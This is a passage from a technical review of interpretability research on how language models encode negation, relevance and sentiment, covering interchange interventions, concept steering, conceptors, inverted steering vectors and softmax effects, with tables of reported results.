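Both models therefore used the negation in the relevant sentence and almost ignored it elsewhere. But distractors that share nothing with the claim are easy to ignore, and "John did not visit PlaceB" would have been a harder one.

### Swapping part of an activation

A model could answer correctly without computing m and ρ, so Doan and colleagues tested for the two values with interchange interventions. They ran the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, replaced part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and let the model finish its computation. If that part holds ρ, the answer should change as though only ρ had changed.

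They didn't know in advance which part to swap, so they learned it with distributed alignment search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as a kind of activation patching on a transformed set of axes. It looks for a subspace, a set of directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix B. The swap is

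h_new = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

BBᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the source and base activations that lies within the subspace. For example, if the base activation is (1, 5), the source activation is (−1, 2) and the subspace is the first axis, the new activation is (−1, 5). Training adjusts B until the answers after a swap match the hypothesis, while the model stays fixed. Doan and colleagues used 64-dimensional subspaces and tested them on events held out of training.

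A method that searches for agreement with a hypothesis can find it too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) questions whether a good fit is enough evidence that a network implements an algorithm. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) notes that any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted. It recommends restricting the mapping to linear subspaces and using random subspaces as a control. Doan and colleagues used linear subspaces and added tests in which rival explanations predict different answers.

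One such test checks whether a subspace holds the claim's polarity. In the base prompt, the assumption and the claim are both "Jack visited PlaceA", so the answer is "true". In the source prompt, both are "Jack did not visit PlaceA", and the answer is also "true". Transferring only the claim's polarity from the source to the base should pair an affirmative assumption with a negative claim, changing the answer to "false". If the subspace instead held ρ or a copy of the source's answer, the output would stay "true".

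The researchers report the accuracy on whichever control went worst, so one failed control can't disappear in an average. These are the results at the best layers for two token positions:

| Value swapped | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
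| Match, m | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Relative polarity, ρ | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Swapping the individual polarities works fairly reliably at the end of the claim but much less reliably where the model gives its answer, while swapping ρ works at both positions. We would expect this if the model combined the two polarities between those positions. As a further check, the researchers scrambled each subspace with values from other prompts. At the end of the claim, this lowered accuracy by 36–60 percentage points more than scrambling a random subspace of the same size.

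When the content matches, ρ is +1 exactly when the answer is "true", so the near-perfect figures for ρ may only show that the subspace holds the model's decision. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't separate ρ from the decision. I find the results for m more informative, because one control for m changed a mismatch into a match and required the answer to follow the base prompt's polarities, even when the source's answer was the opposite.

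To test whether the two values work together, the researchers started from a prompt whose answer was "unknown" and swapped in a match from one source and ρ from another. The model then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 63–99% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% when they swapped only one value.

However, the ρ subspace behaved differently in prompts with and without a match. Swapping the same value of ρ into a base prompt with a match should leave the answer unchanged. The answer stayed the same in 86–98% of cases when the source prompt also had a match, but in only 0.1–13.5% when it didn't. The model may compute ρ only once it has found a match, or may represent it differently without one. The experiments therefore support an interaction between relevance and polarity, but don't establish that the model multiplies two fixed quantities.

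The researchers trained the subspace for ρ only on "did not", but it transferred to "never" and "failed to" with at least 98% accuracy. In natural sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard inference dataset, swapping ρ at the answer position kept or reversed the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84–95% of cases.

### Relevance and sign compared with support and opposition

When at most one assumption matches the claim, m and ρ contain the same information as separate measures of support and opposition:

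support = m(1 + ρ)/2, opposition = m(1 − ρ)/2

The balance is then mρ and the total evidence is m. A false claim has a balance of −1 and a total of 1, while an unknown one has 0 for both. The scheme therefore separates "false" from "unknown", which a probe trained on "true" versus everything else may not do.

The scheme handles denial and absence but not every kind of opposition, because it counts only assumptions with the same content as the claim. Doan and colleagues give the example of "No one visited PlaceA", which makes "John visited PlaceA" false. The subjects differ, so m is 0 and the formula returns "unknown". By the same rule, "She was cruel" would be irrelevant to the claim "She was kind", so covering opposites would need a broader test of relevance.

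The two descriptions differ when assumptions conflict, which the study excludes. If each assumption still had its own m and ρ, the sum of m would be the total evidence and the sum of m × ρ the balance. The formula's answer depends only on the balance, so it would be "unknown" both when one assumption agrees and one disagrees and when no assumption is relevant. The sum of m would still differ between these cases (2 versus 0), if the model keeps it. Researchers could check whether it does by putting both "John visited PlaceA" and "John did not visit PlaceA" in the prompt and reading the match subspace. They would also need to offer a fourth answer, such as "contradictory", because in classical logic these assumptions imply both the claim and its negation.

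## What happens when a concept direction is added or subtracted

If support and opposition are two ends of one axis, adding the direction for positive sentiment to a model's activations should make its text more positive, and subtracting it should make the text negative, not just neutral. In practice, the two operations often have unequal effects. This is limited evidence that support and opposition are separate signals, because a single axis can also produce unequal effects.

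### Adding, subtracting and removing

Steering replaces an activation h with

h_new = h + αv

where v is the concept direction and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. Removing the direction is a different operation, known as directional ablation. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives its formula, for a v of length 1, as

h_new = h − (v·h)v

The product v·h measures how far the activation extends along v, so the new activation has no component along v. The table shows what each operation does to the sentiment component of three texts.

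| Text | Original | After subtracting 4 | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Criticism | −2 | −6 | 0 |

Subtraction pushes every text towards the negative end. Removal makes praise less positive and criticism less negative, so it can show whether the model uses the information along v, but not what lies at the negative end. Removal also assumes that 0 is neutral. If neutral texts had a component of 1, removal would leave all three texts slightly on the negative side.

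How the researcher built v determines whether subtracting it can distinguish one axis from two signals. Suppose a model stores support and opposition as separate numbers, with praise at (1, 0), criticism at (0, 1) and neutral text at (0, 0). The usual sentiment vector is praise minus criticism, or (1, −1). Subtracting it from neutral text gives (−1, 1), which raises opposition, so the text should turn critical just as it would with a single axis. A vector from neutral text to praise is (1, 0), and subtracting that from neutral text gives (−1, 0), which lowers support but leaves opposition at 0.

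With a single axis, a direction measured from neutral text and one measured between opposites would lie on the same line, and subtracting either would make the model produce criticism. The direction measured from neutral text therefore gives the more informative test, but most steering studies use the difference between opposites.

### Concepts with one end or two

Some concepts have no natural opposite to steer towards. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-ended concepts, such as talking like a pirate, from two-ended ones, such as sentiment or political leaning. Making a text less pirate-like brings it closer to ordinary prose, but making it less positive may make it more negative.

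For a two-ended concept, they want to strengthen whichever end a text is already on. An ordinary vector can't do this because it pushes every text the same way. They use a conceptor instead, a matrix C that keeps the directions in which the activations of both positive and negative sentences are large and shrinks the rest. Along each of its axes, it multiplies the activation by

γ = σ / (σ + 1/a²)

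where σ is the average squared size of the training activations along that axis and a is a setting. With a = 1, an axis with σ = 4 keeps 80% of its value, and one with σ = 0.25 keeps 20%.

Suppose the first of these axes is sentiment. The table compares the conceptor with adding the vector (2, 0).

| Text | Original | After adding (2, 0) | After the conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (3, 5) | (5, 5) | (2.4, 1) |
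| Criticism | (−2, 5) | (0, 5) | (−1.6, 1) |

Adding a positive sentiment direction cancels the criticism in a negative text, while the conceptor keeps the sign of each text's sentiment and makes sentiment a larger part of the activation. The conceptor can therefore strengthen both ends of a concept that the model stores on one signed axis, so its success wouldn't imply that each end has a separate mechanism.

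Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2-2B-IT. They measured the win ratio, the share of prompts for which a classifier rates the steered output higher than the unsteered one. On negative prompts, a win evidently means a more negative output, since they interpret a low win ratio there as suppression of the negative end.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
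| Ordinary vector (positive minus negative) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The same vector reversed | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The 0.16 means that the ordinary vector made about 84% of the outputs on negative prompts more positive (ignoring ties). The reversed vector had the opposite effect, making more negative 72% of the outputs on negative prompts and about 79% of those on positive prompts. Both results are what we would expect from a single signed axis. But separate positive and negative signals would produce the same pattern, because the vector is a difference between opposites.

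The conceptor's 0.48 is harder to interpret as a success, because the steered output would beat the unsteered one about half the time even if the method had no consistent effect. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the conceptor as balanced across the two ends, but in these figures it improves results only on positive prompts.

The main comparison used a different vector, the average of both ends minus the average of random sentences. This resembles the topic direction in the earlier kindness example, which separates sentences about kindness or cruelty from unrelated ones. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor scored 0.68 for sentiment and this vector 0.56.

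Steering can also break the output. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if it more than doubled the average length of the output, usually through repetition. For the vector in the main comparison, 30% of settings were degenerate, compared with 13% for a conceptor version that blends the new activation with the original. The version that replaces the activation completely typically had higher win ratios, but 38% of its settings were degenerate.

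### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

In the sentiment experiment, the direction that was higher for positive text also made text more positive when added. By contrast, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports many directions that are higher when a concept is present but make the model express that concept less when added and more when subtracted.

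The researchers looked for these inverted vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. They used three models and five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (preferring short-term rewards). For each head, they computed the difference between the average outputs with and without the concept, then steered along it while the model answered multiple-choice questions. An inverted vector had to pass three tests:

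- **Detection.** The direction had to separate examples with and without the concept, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The cut-off was 0.80 for truthfulness and somewhat higher for the largest model.
- **Consistency.** The rank correlation between α and the concept's score had to be −0.5 or lower, so that adding more of the direction generally lowered the score.
- **Effect size.** Among the vectors that passed the first two tests, the researchers chose the three with the largest gap between the best score under subtraction and the worst under addition.

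Steering strengths that damaged the output were discarded first, and the chosen vectors were measured again on new questions. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's score for wealth-seeking fell steadily as the steering strength α increased.

This procedure was designed to select equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors, 45 of each, so a full count for Gemma 3 12B is more informative about how common each kind is. The count covers every combination of head and concept that passed the detection test and had an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8.

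| Location | Candidates | Minimum effect | Inverted | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 0.1 | 85 | 95 |
| Attention heads | 529 | 0.5 | 21 | 32 |
| Whole layer outputs | 91 | 0.1 | 4 | 13 |
| Whole layer outputs | 91 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

In attention heads, 16% of candidates were inverted vectors and 18% were regular ones. Inverted vectors were rare in the residual stream, where most of the probes discussed so far operate.

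Torop and colleagues also measured how steering one head affects later heads that detect the same concept. They divided the average change in a later head's score by the score's normal spread and calculated how this ratio varied with α. Adding a regular vector usually raised the later scores, as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted vector lowered them, as if it were absent. The average effect on later heads distinguished the two kinds of vector with an AUROC of 0.91, even though the researchers measured it before the model had written anything.

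Torop and colleagues describe this pattern as a correlate of inversion, not its cause. One possible cause, which they didn't test, is a head that reduces a concept when the concept is too strong. Such a head would have a high output when the concept is present, but that output would subtract the concept from the residual stream. Increasing the output artificially would then suppress the concept. Some attention heads and depletion neurons do behave like this, and this mechanism would explain why inversion is rarer in layer outputs, which combine the effects of many heads.

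They did test whether reversing the sign helps. Inference-time intervention, a standard steering method, adds directions at the heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the heads that appeared to be inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 comparisons. In a separate test on refusal in Gemma, a language model rated the outputs from 1 to 4:

| Method | When promoting refusal | When suppressing refusal |
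|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| All heads in the usual direction | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Inverted heads left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Inverted heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The standard method had almost no effect, apparently because the heads' effects offset one another. Leaving out the inverted heads strengthened the effect, and reversing them strengthened it more.

An inverted vector shows that a probe's sign can differ from the sign of a direction's causal effect. A positive score at a head with an inverted vector is evidence that the concept is present in the text, but the head may be pushing the output away from that concept. Inversion isn't evidence that a model stores support and opposition separately, since adding and subtracting the vector still have opposite effects.

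### Subtracting a parent concept in mathematics

Mathematical concepts are useful for testing one-ended steering because many have no opposite. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered with parent concepts. For example, "group" is a parent of "abelian group" because every abelian group is a group. Each concept's vector was the average activation on texts about it minus the average over all concepts.

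For twelve pairs of parent and child concepts, Gangloff had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model continue texts about the child while adding or subtracting the parent's vector. A strength of α = 0.36 means the vector is 36% as long as a typical activation. The table shows how many times the parent's name appeared per 100 words.

| Strength | Subtracted | Not steered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
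| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Subtraction made the model name the parent less often. The model had no opposite of a group to write about. A word's frequency also can't fall below zero, which makes absolute changes misleading. At the higher strength, addition had the larger absolute effect, raising the frequency by 0.22 while subtraction lowered it by 0.18, but subtraction had the larger relative effect, dividing the frequency by 1.55 while addition multiplied it by 1.43.

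A second language model compared steered and unsteered texts without labels showing which was which. It rated the text as less about the parent after subtraction, with a net score of −0.18 at a strength of 0.36, but detected no effect from addition. Random directions scored −0.11 in the same comparison, so disturbing the text may explain much of the apparent removal, and therefore some of the apparent asymmetry between subtraction and addition.

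Stronger subtraction had the opposite effect on Gangloff's internal measure. Gangloff computed this measure by running the finished text through the model again without steering and projecting its average activation onto the concept's vector. At strengths of 1.3 and above, subtracting the parent raised the measure by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The measure also rose for related concepts, and the texts Gangloff inspected were incoherent. Without inspecting the texts, a researcher might have concluded that the vector was inverted.

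Gangloff also set the activation's component along the vector to zero. This lowered the internal measure by 0.58 standard deviations and damaged the text less than subtraction did, but the second model detected no concept-specific change in the text.

These vectors may be poor tools for changing what a model writes. Gangloff compared each one with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.01 to 0.03 for mathematical concepts, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions. If a direction barely affects the output when added, a weak effect from subtracting it gives little evidence about whether the concept has a separate opposing signal.

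### Why equal steps can have unequal effects

The softmax at the end of a language model can by itself create an asymmetry between adding and subtracting a direction. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study how steering changes the model's output probabilities. Their section on the asymmetry of steering compares two ways of adding a direction, but the same geometry also explains why addition and subtraction can differ.

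Park and colleagues write λ for the final activation and describe the output by φ, the average of the word vectors in the unembedding matrix, weighted by the words' probabilities. A small step Δλ changes it by

Δφ ≈ Cov(γ) Δλ

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors under the current probabilities. It is small when the model is almost certain of the next word, so the same step has less effect then.

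With only two possible words, "good" and "bad", the probability of "good" is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Steps of 2 in either direction have these effects:

| Starting difference | Subtract 2 | Start | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Adding the concept direction raises the score difference by exactly 2, and subtracting it lowers the difference by the same amount. If the difference starts at 0, the two steps change the probability equally. If it starts at 2, adding raises the probability by 0.10 and subtracting lowers it by 0.38, even though the model has one signed axis in both cases.

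Subtraction can seem to produce neutral text instead of the opposite, and adding a third word to the example shows why. Suppose "good" starts with a score of 3, "bad" with −3 and the neutral word "long" with 0. Each unit of subtraction lowers "good" by 1 and raises "bad" by 1.

| Amount subtracted | "good" | "bad" | "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 95% | 5% |

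Steering never changes the score for "long", but the word's probability rises from 5% to 33% before falling again. A researcher who stopped at 3 or earlier might conclude that subtraction mainly makes the text less positive. Park and colleagues saw a similar leak in Gemma-3-4B. When they steered it from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains", the unrelated word "to" became much more likely partway through.

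Dual steering, the proposed remedy, moves φ rather than λ along the concept direction at each step. It provably changes the unrelated probabilities as little as possible, provided the probe measures the concept perfectly and the concept separates cleanly from everything else. In experiments, it preserved those probabilities better than ordinary steering even when these conditions didn't fully hold. The experiments tested only final representations, so how far the geometry applies to steering in earlier layers is unknown.

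### Controls for separating the explanations

Adding and subtracting a concept direction can have unequal effects because of separate signals, a nonlinear response to one signal, or activations outside their normal range. These explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | Subtracting support makes text neutral, and adding opposition makes it negative | Measure both directions from neutral text |
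| Nonlinear response | The asymmetry changes with the starting text or the scale of measurement | Start from neutral and opposite texts, and measure scores before the softmax |
| Activations out of range | Random directions have similar effects, and the text deteriorates | Use random vectors of the same length, and check fluency at several strengths |

Measuring scores before the softmax removes only the last nonlinearity, and those in earlier layers can still make the effects of adding and subtracting a direction unequal. Suppose a layer after the intervention has two neurons that depend on the same sentiment axis. One promotes praise when the sentiment component exceeds 1, and the other promotes criticism when it falls below −3. Starting from neutral text, where the component is 0, adding 2 produces praise, subtracting 2 does nothing, and subtracting 4 produces criticism. Testing a range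 of strengths would reveal this, while testing only +2 and −2 could wrongly suggest that the axis has only one end.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same strength for addition and subtraction and includes a random direction scaled the same way. Reversing the sign is another useful control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some weak steering raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but some of the gains disappeared or became losses when the directions were reversed. A general effect of small disturbances wouldn't explain that change.

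An asymmetry between adding and subtracting a direction can also reflect a model's existing bias towards certain outputs. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering towards English worked over a wider range of strengths than steering away from it. Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent asymmetry, so the English result seems to come from the models' bias towards English rather than from language steering in general. A bias towards positive or polite text could produce a similar asymmetry for sentiment.

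The output test should check for the opposite concept directly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes an automatic check meant to tell the present tense from the past. It accepted a reply in the future tense because it tested only whether the unwanted tense was absent. Similarly, a test that counts any loss of praise as criticism would count neutral replies as critical.

If support and opposition have overlapping directions, steering one may directly change the other. Researchers can remove the overlap from the support direction before adding it:

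v_new = v_s − (v_s·v_o)v_o

Both directions have length 1 here. The new vector raises the support score without changing the opposition score at that layer. Researchers then need to check that the new vector still has the intended effect. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a vector for one behaviour still produced that behaviour after this correction, but it could also still produce a second one, so overlap between the directions didn't fully explain the link between the two behaviours.

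Because later layers could recreate the link, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also removes the shared directions from the activations at every layer and position. This tests whether the output depends on those directions at all, whereas removing them from the steering vector tests whether the effect needs what the vector adds directly. If adding corrected support still reduced criticism, but stopped doing so once researchers removed the opposition direction throughout the model, the effect would probably pass through the model's own opposition signal. In that case, the two signals would have distinct directions but could not be manipulated separately in the model's output.
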